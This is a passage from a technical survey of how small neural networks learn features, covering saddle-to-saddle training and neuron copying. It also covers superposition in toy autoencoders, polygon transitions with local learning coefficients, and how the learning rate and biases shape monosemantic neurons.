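If a narrow network is at a fixed point, adding a neuron with zero weights gives a wider network that is also at a fixed point. The output and the old neurons' gradients stay the same, and the new neuron's gradient is zero. Splitting a neuron into two suitably scaled copies also works. The best solution for one neuron is therefore a fixed point in every wider network. It is usually a saddle, because the extra neurons can reduce the loss further.

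Invariant manifolds connect these saddles. An invariant manifold is a set of weights that gradient flow never leaves if it starts there. If two neurons have identical weights, they receive identical gradients and remain identical. ReLU neurons whose weights differ only by a positive factor stay proportional, and a neuron with zero weights stays at zero. On such a manifold, a wide network can compute only what a narrower one can. Its effective width is the number of neurons left after combining identical or proportional neurons and removing those with zero weights.

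Training from small weights starts near the saddle where every neuron is zero. If gradient flow leaves this saddle near a manifold with one effective neuron, it approaches the best solution for one neuron and slows down. It then leaves near a manifold with two effective neurons, and so on, so solutions with fewer effective neurons come first. Zhang and colleagues prove that these fixed points and manifolds exist for a broad class of networks, including ReLU networks. Their argument that training follows the manifolds is partly heuristic, and they develop it only for two-layer networks whose units are linear or quadratic in their incoming weights. In tanh networks, the early weights line up but do not lie on such a manifold, so Zhang and colleagues do not expect this progression there in general.

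Effective width doesn't measure how many features each effective neuron carries. In the orthogonal case, the final network has two effective neurons even if there are a hundred features. So when the targets permit it, training that favors few effective neurons also favors packing features together.

### Copies of a neuron

How growth scales with size determines whether many neurons learn the same feature or only one does. In linear networks, strong directions outgrow weak ones in all neurons at once, so every neuron aligns with the strongest direction and they become copies. Zhang and colleagues show that with starting weights of size ε, the weaker directions still have a size of about ε^(1−s₂/s₁) when the strongest reaches order 1, where s₁ and s₂ are the two largest strengths. The 3% of feature 2 left on neuron A follows the same law.

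The growth of quadratic units can be modeled simply as dv/dt = v², so larger values grow faster even in relative terms. If two units start at 0.001 and 0.0009, the second is still below 0.01 when the first reaches 1. A lead of about 10% has grown to more than a hundredfold, so one unit learns the feature and the others remain available for other features. In simulations, adding units shortened the plateaus in a network of this type, because the largest starting values were then closer together, but had little effect in a linear network.

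ReLU neurons that respond to the same inputs behave much like linear ones. If two of them point towards the same feature and one is half as long as the other, it stays half as long while both grow. In the two-feature example, a third neuron like A but half as long would supply a fifth of the output for feature 1. The algorithm's single winner per round is therefore an idealization for ReLU networks. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) likewise finds that when networks learn a target defined by one direction, every hidden neuron aligns with that direction or its opposite. Their relative sizes are set during alignment and barely change afterwards.

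Neurons that are copies of one another are monosemantic if they all point along a single feature, and polysemantic if they all point along D₊. The layer is redundant in both cases. Counting the distinct directions reveals this redundancy, but we have to compare each direction with the features to see which ones it contains.

Neurons that share a feature are not always redundant. Kunin and colleagues analysed a network with quadratic neurons that learns to add numbers on a cycle, as on a clock face. Its features are waves of different frequencies. The utility of a single neuron is highest when it responds only to the strongest frequency, so neurons specialize. In their simulation, 18 neurons split into groups for three frequencies, and the network learned the strongest first. The waves within each group have different phases, so replacing a group with a single neuron would damage the output.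 Six neurons are enough to reach the lowest possible loss for one frequency.

### What makes a neuron win

*It's not a Lottery, it's a Race* (Pinson, 2026) applies these ideas to ReLU networks with one hidden layer that sort inputs into two classes. The title refers to the lottery ticket hypothesis that a large random network contains a small subnetwork that could learn the task nearly as well by itself. Training tends to give such a subnetwork larger weights, and Pinson asks why.

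Each neuron has a target direction γ, which depends on the inputs that activate it. Early in training, γ points along the sum of those inputs from the class the neuron favours minus the sum from the other class. Neurons with similar starting directions respond to similar inputs, so they turn towards similar targets. As a neuron approaches its target, its growth speeds up. If δ is the remaining angle, the product of its incoming and outgoing lengths grows roughly as

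e^(η|γ| cos(δ) t).

The neurons that grow first reduce the error, which shrinks the gradient for every other neuron in the group. The weights of these slower neurons therefore stay small.

The formula treats the angle as nearly constant while the neuron grows, which exaggerates the advantage of a good starting angle. With a fixed set of active inputs and equal incoming and outgoing lengths, the equations for early alignment have an exact solution. A neuron that starts at angle δ₀ ends up with a length proportional to (1 + cos δ₀)/2. A neuron that starts exactly on target therefore ends up only twice as long as one that starts at right angles to it, because the second neuron soon turns toward the target. Larger differences must come from the starting lengths or from |γ|, which depends on which inputs activate the neuron.

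Pinson tested the account on small grey-scale photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. One class contained airplanes and cats, and the other contained cars and birds. In a network with 250 neurons and very small starting weights, trained on 200 images, the neurons aligned strongly before the loss fell. A neuron's starting angle to its target was a good indicator of its final size, and its angle after 500 steps was a better one. Pinson shows this in plots but does not report a correlation coefficient. After training, combining neurons that pointed in almost the same direction reduced the 250 neurons to 150 and raised the loss by only 0.1%.

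That reduction measures copying. Pinson treats a neuron aligned with a target direction as monosemantic, but the target is a sum over all the inputs that activate the neuron. A neuron that responds to both airplanes and cats can therefore be perfectly aligned and still mix the two. The experiment did not check how many neurons mixed features in this way.

Starting weights of a more typical size, with a standard deviation of 0.01, weakened the effect. The initial plateau disappeared, neurons aligned less, and combining them now changed the loss. A neuron's early angle still correlated with its final size, including with 2,000 images. With that many images, the link between angle and growth was less clearly exponential, which Pinson takes as a sign that winners and losers differ less in size.

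## Plateaus and sudden rearrangements when features are packed together

An autoencoder with more features than hidden dimensions often trains in steps. The loss stays nearly level for a while, then drops quickly and levels off again. In the networks of the previous section, such a drop came from a dormant neuron becoming active. Here the hidden dimensions are already in use, so the network usually has to rearrange its existing features to represent another one well.

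### Jumps in dimensionality

Elhage and colleagues plotted the dimensionality of each feature, its share of a hidden dimension, as they trained a network with many equally important and equally sparse features. All features ended in opposite pairs, with half a dimension per feature, but the dimensionalities of some jumped between separate levels along the way, and some features swapped places. The loss dropped at the same moments, very slightly at the first jump and more at the second.

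A small example with the simplified loss shows why several features can jump at once. Put four features into two dimensions with the encoding vectors

W_1 = (1, 0),  W_2 = W_3 = (0, 0.71),  W_4 = (0, −1).

The dimensionalities are 1, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. This is a fixed point, and its loss is 1 because the network represents features 2 and 3 identically. It is also a saddle: if W_2 tips slightly to the left, by an amount u, the loss falls by u². The flow can then carry W_2 round to (−1, 0) while W_3 stretches to (0, 1), which brings the loss to zero and gives every feature a dimensionality of 1/2. Feature 1's dimensionality has halved because W_2 now lies on the same line as W_1, even though W_1 ends where it began.

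In the spectral theory of Ivanov and colleagues, once features have sorted into perpendicular groups, capacity no longer moves between the groups, so dimensionality can change substantially only if the groups change.

Elhage and colleagues suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger models are made up of many small jumps like these. They showed the jumps in one network, chosen for its simple final state, and describe the topic as a brief detour that needs more detailed work.

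### Six features on the way to an octahedron

Their other example has six features in three hidden dimensions. The features form two sets of three, with correlated features within each set. Training went through distinct stages, visible in the loss curve, and each stage corresponded to a simple geometric change in the encoding vectors. The network started with a linear solution similar to principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. It then moved to a better, nonlinear solution. At the end, the six vectors pointed to the corners of an octahedron, with each feature opposite one from the other set.

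This final shape suits the data well. Any two corners of an octahedron that aren't opposite are at right angles as seen from the centre, so features from the same set, which tend to occur together, don't interfere.

Different runs reached the octahedron by different routes. Some went directly into a triangular antiprism, in which each set forms a triangle and one triangle is twisted relative to the other. Others arranged features into opposite pairs. Elhage and colleagues presume that the route depends on which arrangement is closest when the preceding stage ends. An antiprism with a twist of 60 degrees can become an octahedron through a change in height alone. If all vectors have length 1 and the triangles lie at heights h and −h, two features in the same set have the dot product (3h² − 1)/2. This is zero at h ≈ 0.58, where the antiprism is exactly an octahedron.

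The starting weights affected the path here but not the final shape, though with six independent features in two dimensions they can affect both.

### Observed transitions between polygons

Chen and colleagues trained the autoencoder with six features and two hidden dimensions to see whether the critical points they had calculated, mostly regular polygons, explain its plateaus. They drew 1,000 training samples, each with a single active feature, and used stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of samples, in this case 20. The learning rate was 0.005, and training lasted 4,500 passes through the data, or 225,000 steps. To make the runs pass through high-loss critical points early, they started each one near a 4-gon, with random noise of standard deviation 0.01 added to the weights. In another experiment, they started 400 runs from weights sampled from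 a Bayesian posterior, described below.

The plateaus matched the calculated critical points. The transitions between them are easier to follow if the six features are sorted into three kinds. A feature can be represented by a corner of the polygon, it can have a zero vector and a bias of 1/12, so that its output is a constant guess, or it can be silent, with a bias so negative that its output is zero for every input. The longest observed sequence ran through the first four rows of this table. The losses of the 4-gons are calculated from the loss formula, and the last column refers to a measure of complexity explained in the next part.

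| Arrangement | Represented | Constant guess | Silent | Loss | Estimated learning coefficient (exact value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-gon with a silent corner | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.153 | 4.1 |
| 4-gon | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.104 | 5.8 |
| 5-gon, sixth feature silent | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.069 | 7.7 (7) |
| 5-gon, sixth feature constant | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.062 | 9.9 (8.5) |
| 6-gon, never reached | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.048 | 9.0 (8.5) |

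Other runs began with more silent features and stopped earlier, at 4-gons with two, three or four represented features. Transitions were uncommon. Chen and colleagues ran 30 random seeds, and their appendix shows seven runs with a transition besides the example in the main text.

Sorting the features this way shows a pattern that the paper does not mention. In every observed transition except the last step of the longest sequence, one feature changes from a constant guess to being represented, and the number of silent features stays the same. This happens because, as at the pentagon, a constant output receives a gradient but a silent one does not. A run that begins with three silent features should therefore end with three represented features, however long it trains. In the exception, the sixth feature goes from silent to constant, which presumably requires its output to be close enough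 to active that small fluctuations can switch it on.

Even a constant feature can't always gain a vector without first raising the loss. In the 4-gon with one constant and one silent feature, giving the constant feature a vector of small length ε while holding the other weights fixed raises the loss by 1.25ε², in units where an ignored feature contributes 1. The corresponding increase at the 5-gon, calculated earlier, was 1.67ε². So the observed step from four corners to five also seems to start slightly uphill, and the randomness of small batches probably helps runs get past the rise.

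The step from the 5-gon to the 6-gon never appeared in training. Chen and colleagues don't rule it out, and suggest that it may be unlikely at any given moment.

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, also found pentagons, in autoencoders with two hidden dimensions and 10,000 features. On large training sets, the network arranged five features in a pentagon and largely left out the other 9,995. These pentagons may not be another case of training stopping too soon. A heptagon would have a lower loss if every input contained only one feature, but their inputs contained about ten active features on average, and they give a separate argument for expecting about five represented features. They also sometimes kept only the best of several runs to avoid local minima.

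Networks trained on small datasets memorized the individual examples, so the examples formed the polygon instead of the features. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Jermyn reported that networks learned features once each feature appeared roughly ten times. Each feature appears about 167 times in Chen and colleagues' data, so memorization is unlikely to explain why their runs stop at the 5-gon.

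### Measuring how tightly a solution is pinned down

Two solutions can also differ in how many changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) calls this degeneracy and measures it with the local learning coefficient, written ℓ here. Around a minimum, the volume of the region where the loss is within ε of its minimum value shrinks roughly like ε^ℓ as ε approaches zero. A small ℓ means that many nearby weights do almost equally well, so specifying the solution takes little precision.

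For an ordinary bowl in d dimensions, the region is a ball or ellipsoid with a radius proportional to √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so ℓ = d/2. Every flat direction lowers ℓ by one half. The 6-gon has 12 weights and 6 biases, and only rotation leaves the loss unchanged, so ℓ = 17/2 = 8.5. At the 5-gon with a silent sixth feature, small changes to that feature's vector and bias also leave the loss unchanged, which adds three flat directions and gives ℓ = 14/2 = 7. If the sixth feature has a constant output instead, its bias must be exactly 1/12 and its vector zero, so ℓ is 8.5 again.

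Counting directions gives the correct ℓ only when the flat directions form a smooth surface. The loss u²v² is zero along both axes, which cross at the origin. All its second derivatives are zero there, so counting from the Hessian gives ℓ = 0, but the true value is 1/2. The 4-gon is also difficult, as it was for the Hessian test, and Chen and colleagues had to estimate ℓ numerically for six features.

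Their estimator starts a short, noisy training run at the current weights and measures how much the loss rises on average. Noise along flat directions does not raise the loss, so a small rise indicates a small ℓ. The estimate can be negative if the noisy run reaches a lower plateau, as happened at some of the most degenerate points. The estimates were also higher for the 5-gon with a constant sixth feature than for the 6-gon, although the exact values are equal. They are better at ranking points with very different values of ℓ than points with similar values.

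### Where the Bayesian posterior puts the 6-gon

A Bayesian calculation follows no training path. It gives every setting of the weights a probability, based on a prior distribution and on how well the weights fit N training samples. The posterior is the resulting distribution over weights. For large N, the negative logarithm of the total probability in a region around a critical point is approximately

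F = N·L + ℓ log N + c,

where L is the loss at the point and c is treated as constant. The region with the lowest F holds the most probability. When N is small, a low ℓ can make up for a high loss. As N grows, the loss term grows faster than the logarithm, and better-fitting solutions take over even if they are less degenerate.

For the 5-gon and the 6-gon, the loss differs by 0.02055 and ℓ by 1.5. Chen and colleagues used a prior that makes large weights less probable, which adds 2.75 to c for the 6-gon. The two values of F are therefore equal when

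0.02055 N = 1.5 log N + 2.75,

or N ≈ 601. Without the contribution from the prior, the crossover would come at about 445. They then sampled weights from the posterior at different sample sizes, using ten datasets for each, and found that most of the probability moved from the 5-gon to the 6-gon between 600 and 700 samples. This is good agreement for a formula that is exact only as N goes to infinity. Below about 400 samples, neither the formula nor the classification of the sampled weights is reliable.

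The training runs stopped at the 5-gon even though the 6-gon had more posterior probability at the 1,000 samples they used. The difference in complexity can't be the obstacle, because once the sixth feature has a constant output, the 5-gon and the 6-gon have the same ℓ, and the formula puts their crossover at only about 200 samples. Gradient descent doesn't reach the 6-gon because it has no easy path there. The sampling algorithm had the same difficulty at 4,000 samples. Most of its chains started at the 5-gon with a constant sixth feature and rarely left, and only one of those chains found the 6-gon.

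Chen and colleagues propose that each transition seen in training should have a counterpart in the posterior at some sample size, but that a transition in the posterior need not occur in training. The formula places the counterpart of the step from the 4-gon to the 5-gon at about 380 samples. The evidence is inconclusive for two of the other observed transitions, because their counterparts would fall at sample sizes where small errors in ℓ or c change the answer.

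### Does training move from simple to complex solutions?

Chen and colleagues conclude from these experiments that training moves from simple solutions with high loss to complex ones with low loss. Every transition they observed lowered the loss and raised the estimated ℓ. In the 400 runs that started from posterior samples, plateaus with lower loss also had higher estimates of ℓ. The general theory of saddle-to-saddle training predicts a similar order, with effective width in place of ℓ.

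Gradient descent is designed to lower the loss, so only the rise in ℓ counts as a finding. The evidence for that rise is a small number of transitions, in runs that started where the researchers expected high-loss plateaus. ℓ also doesn't simply measure the number of features represented. When the sixth feature goes from silent to constant, ℓ rises from 7 to 8.5, but the network still represents five features. If the network then moved to the 6-gon, it would represent a sixth feature, but ℓ would not rise.

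*Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026) reports an apparent counterexample in an autoencoder of the same size, trained with Adam on data in which each feature was active in 0.1% of inputs and features varied in importance. At the main transition, around step 250, the loss dropped and the estimated ℓ fell by a factor of 3.3. But this compares only step 0 with step 250, and the random weights at step 0 are not a fixed point, so the result doesn't contradict a rise from one plateau to the next. It does count against the broader claim that estimated complexity rises throughout training.

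In the networks that Henighan and colleagues studied, Jermyn also saw some runs briefly learn general features and then lose them by the end of training. This happened on training sets of intermediate size, where a network can reduce its training loss either by learning features or by memorizing examples. So even within this small family of autoencoders, a falling training loss doesn't guarantee that the network is representing more features.

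### Learning faster by sharing dimensions

Packing features together also changes how fast a network learns them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, compared training with and without superposition on 1,024 features. Feature i is active with a probability proportional to i^(−a), so later features are rarer, and its target is its value multiplied by i^(−b). The network computes

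ReLU(WᵀBWx + bias).

The matrix W contains random m-dimensional encoding vectors of length 1 and stays fixed, so training adjusts only the m-by-m matrix B and the biases. The comparison network has 1,024 hidden dimensions, one for each feature, and no ReLU or bias.

Without superposition, each feature has its own entry in B, which approaches its target at a rate proportional to the feature's variance. Common features come first and rare ones wait. In the middle of training, the combined loss falls as a power of time, t^(−α), with

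α = (a + 2b − 1)/a.

For a = 1.1 and b = 0, α is about 0.09, so doubling the training time lowers the loss by only 6%. With superposition, the measured exponent was close to 1 for different values of a, b and m, so doubling the time roughly halves the loss. The errors of individual features also fell together instead of one after another. When the network without superposition had learned about 400 features, the one with superposition was making progress on all 1,024.

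The advantage is temporary because a narrow network can't reproduce every feature accurately. Its loss levels off while the wide network's keeps falling towards zero. The final loss was proportional to about m^(−1.3).

To see where the speed comes from, Chen, Chen and colleagues analysed a simpler linear network with its features in groups. All g features in a group have the same encoding vector, which lies on a single neuron. If V is the sum of their variances and every target equals the feature's value, the group's entry β in B follows

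dβ/dt = η(V − gVβ),

β(t) = (1/g)(1 − e^(−ηgVt)).

The group therefore learns at a rate proportional to its size times its summed variance. For g features of equal variance σ², this product is g²σ², compared with σ² for a feature on its own neuron.

Only part of this speed is useful, because the extra factor of g comes from β stopping at 1/g instead of 1. The starting slope of β is ηV, without that factor. Once β reaches 1/g, an active feature produces 1/g of its value at its own output and at every other output in the group. The group's total error is then the same as if the network had learned one of the features perfectly and ignored the rest.

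Two features with variance 1 and η = 1 show the trade-off. The losses, including the factor of one half that the paper uses, are

separate neurons: e^(−2t),

shared neuron: ½ + ½e^(−8t).

The loss starts at 1 whether the features share a neuron or have separate ones. At first it falls twice as fast on the shared neuron, because each feature's signal also trains the weight that the other uses. Separate neurons catch up at t ≈ 0.30, when both losses are about 0.54. After that, the shared neuron has the higher loss, which levels off at ½.

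Random encoding vectors spread this effect over the whole layer. In the limit of many more features than dimensions, the linear theory gives all of B a single learning rate, proportional to (n/m)² times the average variance, so rare features no longer delay the rest. This explains why features are learned together, but a single rate produces an exponential approach to a plateau, not a power law. Chen, Chen and colleagues state that the linear theory does not account for the exponent of 1, which appears only with the ReLU and the bias, and they leave its origin unexplained. Since the comparison network had neither, their main experiment doesn't separate the effect of superposition from the effect of the ReLU and the bias.

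The fixed encoding vectors also limit what the experiment can show about how features come to share neurons. Since the features could not regroup, the smooth fall in loss doesn't come from the kind of jumps that Elhage and colleagues described. The researchers also imposed the overlap, so the result doesn't show that gradient descent produces superposition because it speeds up training. They repeated the experiment with trainable encoding vectors for a = 1.1 and b = 0. The exponents stayed between 0.99 and 1.08 and the loss was slightly lower, but the researchers did not report how the vectors rearranged.

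## What the learning rate and other training settings change

Most of the calculations so far used gradient flow. Real training takes finite steps, and a large step can overshoot a minimum or land in a different basin of attraction. The learning rate η can therefore affect which features share a neuron.

### The largest step a minimum tolerates

Close to a minimum, the gradient is approximately Hδ, where H is the Hessian and δ the displacement from the minimum. One step of gradient descent therefore gives

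δ_new = (I − ηH)δ,

where I is the identity matrix. Along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue μ, each step multiplies the displacement by 1 − ημ. The displacement shrinks if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which for positive μ means η < 2/μ. The largest eigenvalue, the sharpness, sets the tightest limit, so gradient descent can settle at a minimum only if

η < 2/sharpness.

If the learning rate η is between half this limit and the limit, the displacement along the sharpest direction changes sign at every step but still shrinks.

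For a single weight with loss (1 − a²)², the update is

a_new = a + 4ηa(1 − a²).

The sharpness at a = 1 is 8, so the limit is η = 0.25. *The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) analyses the same update beyond this limit, using a loss a quarter as large. Its thresholds, converted to the loss used here, are as follows.

| Learning rate η | What the weight does |
|---|---|
| below 0.207 | settles at 1 or −1, and the loss falls at every step |
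| 0.207 to 0.25 | settles at 1 or −1, but the loss can rise on the way |
| 0.25 to 0.309 | alternates between two values of the same sign |
| 0.309 to 0.40 | follows longer cycles or, above about 0.326, often moves chaotically, but keeps its sign |
| 0.40 to 0.5 | stays bounded but can change sign |
| above 0.5 | diverges from almost every start |

At η = 0.28, for example, the weight alternates between about 0.80 and 1.12. *From Stability to Chaos* (2023) likewise divides the behaviour of a cubic map into five phases according to the step size of gradient descent.

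A very large starting weight can change sign even when η is below 0.25. Hofmann shows that the first step flips the sign of any weight larger than √(1 + 1/(4η)), which is 1.5 for η = 0.2. At that learning rate, a weight that starts at 1.6 jumps to about −0.40 and settles at −1, whereas gradient flow would take it to 1. A weight that starts above about 1.87 diverges.

### Sharpness does not choose between sharing and separation

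In the simplest case, the stability limit rules out neither shared nor dedicated neurons. The following calculation extends the single-weight rule to two features and is not from a published source.

Suppose two features never occur together, and a network with two neurons and no penalty either gives each feature its own neuron (W = [1 0; 0 1]) or has them share one (W = [1 −1; 0 0]). In both arrangements, the loss has a curvature of 8 when the length of either encoding vector changes. In the shared arrangement, the overlap is −1, so interference is zero nearby and turning the vectors does not change the loss. In the dedicated arrangement, turning the vectors towards each other also has a curvature of 8, and turning them apart does not change the loss. The sharpness is therefore 8 in both arrangements. An L1 penalty of λ = 0.1 lowers the curvature along each vector to about 7.7 in both. A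 learning rate small enough for one arrangement is therefore small enough for the other.

The learning rate can still matter by changing the signs of the weights, because two features can share a neuron without interference only if their weights have opposite signs. With one neuron, no penalty and opposite signs, each weight follows the single-weight rule independently. If η is between 0.40 and 0.5, one weight can change sign while the other doesn't. Once the signs are equal, each step multiplies both weights by the same factor, 1 + 4η(1 − a² − b²), so they can only change sign together. A long initial phase at a learning rate in this range would therefore usually end the interference-free sharing, and lowering η afterwards would not restore it. Below η = 0.25, a weight can change sign only if its magnitude is above about 1.41, which is unlikely if the encoding vectors start with lengths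 near 1.

The L1 penalty adds another way for a weight to cross zero. When two features whose weights have the same sign compete for a neuron, a finite step can carry the losing weight past zero to the opposite sign, where it no longer interferes with the other. But the weight lands less than ηλ from zero, and it must be about λ/4 in size to grow against the penalty. As long as η is at most 0.25, the weight is too small to grow and keeps crossing zero.

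### A large step can create a shared pair

With two neurons, finite steps can change the outcome even when the learning rate is well below the stability limit. Suppose both encoding vectors have length 1, the angle between them is less than 90 degrees and the L1 penalty is weak. Under gradient flow, interference pushes the vectors apart until they are perpendicular. Except in an exact tie, two perpendicular vectors in a plane have their largest weights on different neurons, so the penalty then gives each feature its own neuron.

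To see what a finite step does, split the vectors into a common part of length x along the line midway between them and opposite parts of length y across it. While the angle is below 90 degrees, the update is

x_new = x + 4ηx(1 − 2x²),  y_new = y + 4ηy(1 − 2y²).

Each equation is the single-weight rule with a resting point of 1/√2 instead of 1. When x and y both reach that point, the vectors are perpendicular. The vectors approach a right angle without passing it if the learning rate η is at most 1/8, but they can overshoot at larger rates.

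With an angle of 45 degrees between the vectors and η = 0.2, one step changes x from 0.92 to 0.40 and y from 0.38 to 0.60, which opens the angle to about 112 degrees. The overlap is now negative, so interference stops and the vectors regain their length without turning back. For about a quarter of the pair's possible orientations relative to the neuron axes, both vectors now have their largest weight on the same neuron, with opposite signs. In those cases, the penalty turns both vectors towards that neuron, and the features end up sharing it. Gradient flow from the same starting points would never produce this result.

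If all starting angles and orientations are equally likely, gradient flow ends with a shared neuron in 25% of cases and gradient descent with η = 0.2 in about 32%. Here the larger step increases sharing, even though both arrangements are stable and have the same loss.

In a wide layer, this effect should be much smaller for any single pair of features, because random encoding vectors start with overlaps of only about 1/√m and an overshoot leaves them only slightly more than 90 degrees apart. The calculation also leaves out each feature's interactions with many others. The published test of the n²/(4m) law varied the number of neurons, so it gives no direct evidence about the learning rate.

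### The edge of stability

In larger networks, gradient descent often reaches the stability limit without diverging. Cohen and colleagues observed in 2021 that the sharpness rises during training and then levels off near or slightly above 2/η, a behaviour called the edge of stability (summarized in Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues, 2022, *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"*). The loss goes up and down from step to step but still falls over longer periods.

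Ahn and colleagues use a network of one linear neuron to explain how this can happen. The neuron's incoming weight is x, its outgoing weight is y, and the loss is ℓ(xy). The function ℓ is symmetric, has its minimum at zero, and grows no faster than a straight line; one example is √(1 + s²). Every point with x = 0 is a minimum, and its sharpness is y². Gradient flow keeps y² − x² constant, so if it starts at x = 1 and y = 6, it ends at a minimum with sharpness 35.

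With η = 0.1, the limit is 2/η = 20, so gradient descent can't stay there. Near x = 0, each step multiplies x by about 1 − ηy². This factor is below −1, so x jumps back and forth across zero with growing size. The update for y is

y_new = y − η ℓ'(xy) x.

For positive y, the product ℓ'(xy)x is positive whatever the sign of x, so every jump lowers y. The jumps die out once y² falls below 20, and training settles at a minimum with sharpness close to 20. The large step thus leads to a flatter minimum than gradient flow would reach.

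All zero-loss solutions of the simplified autoencoder have a curvature of 8 along each encoding vector, so training can't move it to a flatter one. A network with separate incoming and outgoing weights, or with trainable biases, has more freedom to reach a flatter solution.

### A bias that only large steps can learn

Ahn and colleagues show that training settings can change a bias. Their inputs have d = 200 coordinates. One randomly chosen coordinate contains a signal of +3 or −3, every coordinate also contains Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and the label is the sign of the signal. Each coordinate has two ReLU neurons, one for positive values and one for negative values, but the researchers train only three numbers: an outgoing weight a⁺ shared by the positive neurons, an outgoing weight a⁻ shared by the negative neurons, and a bias b shared by all 400 neurons.

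A good solution has a negative b. Each neuron then stays off until its input exceeds |b|, which removes most of the noise but lets a strong signal through. Ahn and colleagues call this a threshold neuron. Lowering b from 0 to −0.5 cuts the average activation from noise with standard deviation 1 from 0.40 to 0.20, while the activation from a signal of 3 falls only from 3 to 2.5.

They trained the network on 300 examples, starting with b = 0, and chose the number of steps so that steps times η always equalled 10. At η = 0.000025 and η = 0.00025, the bias hardly moved. At η = 0.0025, it fell clearly, while the loss rose and fell and the sum of the outgoing weights swung between positive and negative values. Test accuracy also increased with the learning rate. The change came close to the predicted threshold

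η = 8π/d² ≈ 0.00063.

This threshold follows from the same rule as before. Noise activates many neurons at once and adds an average of A·g(b) to the output, where A = d(a⁺ + a⁻) and g(b) is the average activation that noise produces in one neuron. This offset is the same for both labels, so training removes it. It can do so by bringing A to zero or by lowering b until g(b) is small. With small steps, A reaches zero first and b stays near its starting value. The sharpness there is about d²g(b)²/2, which equals d²/(4π) at b = 0. If 2/η is smaller than this, A overshoots zero and changes sign repeatedly, and b falls at every step. Training can settle only once

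g(b) < 2/√(ηd²).

At η = 0.0025, the right side is 0.2, so b has to fall to about −0.5.

Ahn and colleagues prove the threshold for a simplified model of the early phase of training. The final bias is of order 1/d² when the learning rate is below the threshold, but above it the final bias stays away from zero however large d is. At η = 10π/d², for example, the final bias is below −0.087.

A negative bias matters for neuron sharing because interference in a crowded layer resembles noise. A negative bias on a hidden neuron can stop overlapping features from activating it, just as a negative output bias removes small false outputs in the autoencoder. Ahn and colleagues did not test this, because each neuron in their network was assigned to one coordinate from the start. They also trained an image classifier and a network that had to learn the feature directions itself. The loss again oscillated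 and the biases fell, but they did not measure how many features each neuron carried.

### Higher learning rates and monosemantic neurons

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* did measure this. In its main task, a fixed random matrix compresses 512 features into 64 input coordinates, and a network with 1,024 ReLU neurons has to recover the original features. Each feature is present in 1 of every 64 inputs, with a random value between 0 and 1, so an average input contains eight features. The researchers switched on one feature at a time, divided each neuron's largest activation by the sum of its activations over all features, and called the neuron monosemantic if this ratio exceeded 0.999.

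Models trained at different learning rates reached nearly the same loss, but those trained at higher rates had many more monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and five had two. The other four had neurons with ratios between 0.9 and 0.999. At low rates, a large share of the neurons were polysemantic, and most of these responded to most of the features. The trend was the same when some features were much rarer than others.

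These polysemantic neurons differ from the accidental pairs in the autoencoder. This network has twice as many neurons as features, but its input has only 64 coordinates, so every feature direction must overlap with others. The researchers could not work out the algorithm that the most polysemantic models used.

Monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, and polysemantic ones had positive biases. The negative bias sets a threshold for responding, and a rough calculation shows why this helps. If the compressed feature directions have length 1, two of them typically overlap by about 1/√64 = 0.125. With eight other features present, the interference on one feature's neuron is typically about 0.2. In the trained models, a monosemantic neuron began to respond when its feature reached about 0.4, which is high enough to filter out most of that interference. When features were four times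 rarer, there was less interference and the threshold fell to about 0.3.

To test the role of the biases, the researchers started them at around −1. No neuron was active at first, so the network had no gradient. They slowly decayed the biases towards zero, which brought neurons into use, and stopped the decay halfway through training. Models became highly monosemantic at every learning rate, including low ones. Their final loss was comparable, and they were about as monosemantic as the best model trained with an L1 penalty.

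Even these models kept a group of polysemantic neurons with positive biases. Models with 32 input coordinates had 33 of these neurons, those with 64 had 65, and those with 128 had 130. Together, the neurons computed an approximately linear function that slightly raised the output for each feature. This improves the estimates because a weak signal might come from a feature that is present. A linear function of 64 inputs needs about 64 neurons, but the researchers could not explain the 65th.

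The experiment shows that the learning rate can change how many neurons are monosemantic while barely changing the loss. It is reasonable to infer that it does so by moving the biases, because higher rates led to more negative biases, and starting with negative biases removed most of the learning rate's effect. Ahn and colleagues found a mechanism that would produce this pattern, but they studied a different loss with plain gradient descent. This experiment used LAMB, an optimizer that rescales each layer's step to the size of that layer's weights, and gradually lowered the learning rate to zero. The limit 2/sharpness doesn't apply directly to such steps, so the experiment doesn't establish that the high-rate runs were at the edge of stability.

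Starting with negative biases did not reliably make models monosemantic in every task. When the network had to output the absolute difference between two sets of features, many models remained polysemantic even with biases starting at −1, unless the learning rate was high or the biases decayed slowly. The more monosemantic models also had a lower loss on this task, so the different solutions no longer performed equally well.

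The researchers weakly believed that the monosemantic and polysemantic solutions lie in separate basins. They would have expected the number of monosemantic neurons to keep changing after the loss levelled off if a path of equal loss connected the two solutions. In the discussion of the paper, a reader suggested checking this with an existing method for finding low-loss paths between networks. The researchers had not tried the method and were wary of it because attempts to replicate its results had suggested some sensitivity to the optimizer and the learning rate. This concern was about the proposed test rather than their own finding, but it means that separate basins remain an assumption.

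### Large steps do not always favour sparse solutions

*Mind the Drift* (Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) shows that larger steps can make solutions either more or less sparse, even in a very simple network. The network is a diagonal linear network, with one incoming weight v and one outgoing weight u for each input coordinate. It multiplies each input by its product uv and sums the results to predict the output. There are more coordinates than training examples, so many solutions fit the data perfectly, and the question is whether training finds one that uses few coordinates.

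Under gradient flow, u² − v² never changes, and its starting size influences the solution. Small values favour sparse solutions and large values favour dense ones. A finite step changes this quantity to

(1 − z²)(u² − v²),

where z is η times the gradient for that coordinate. As long as z stays between −1 and 1, the effect is the same as starting with smaller weights, which by itself favours sparsity. But it is uneven. Coordinates with large gradients lose more, and using them then becomes relatively expensive. If these are the coordinates that the sparse solution needs, training can end at a denser one. Sanyal and colleagues add up the terms −log|1 − z²| over training and call the total the Gain.

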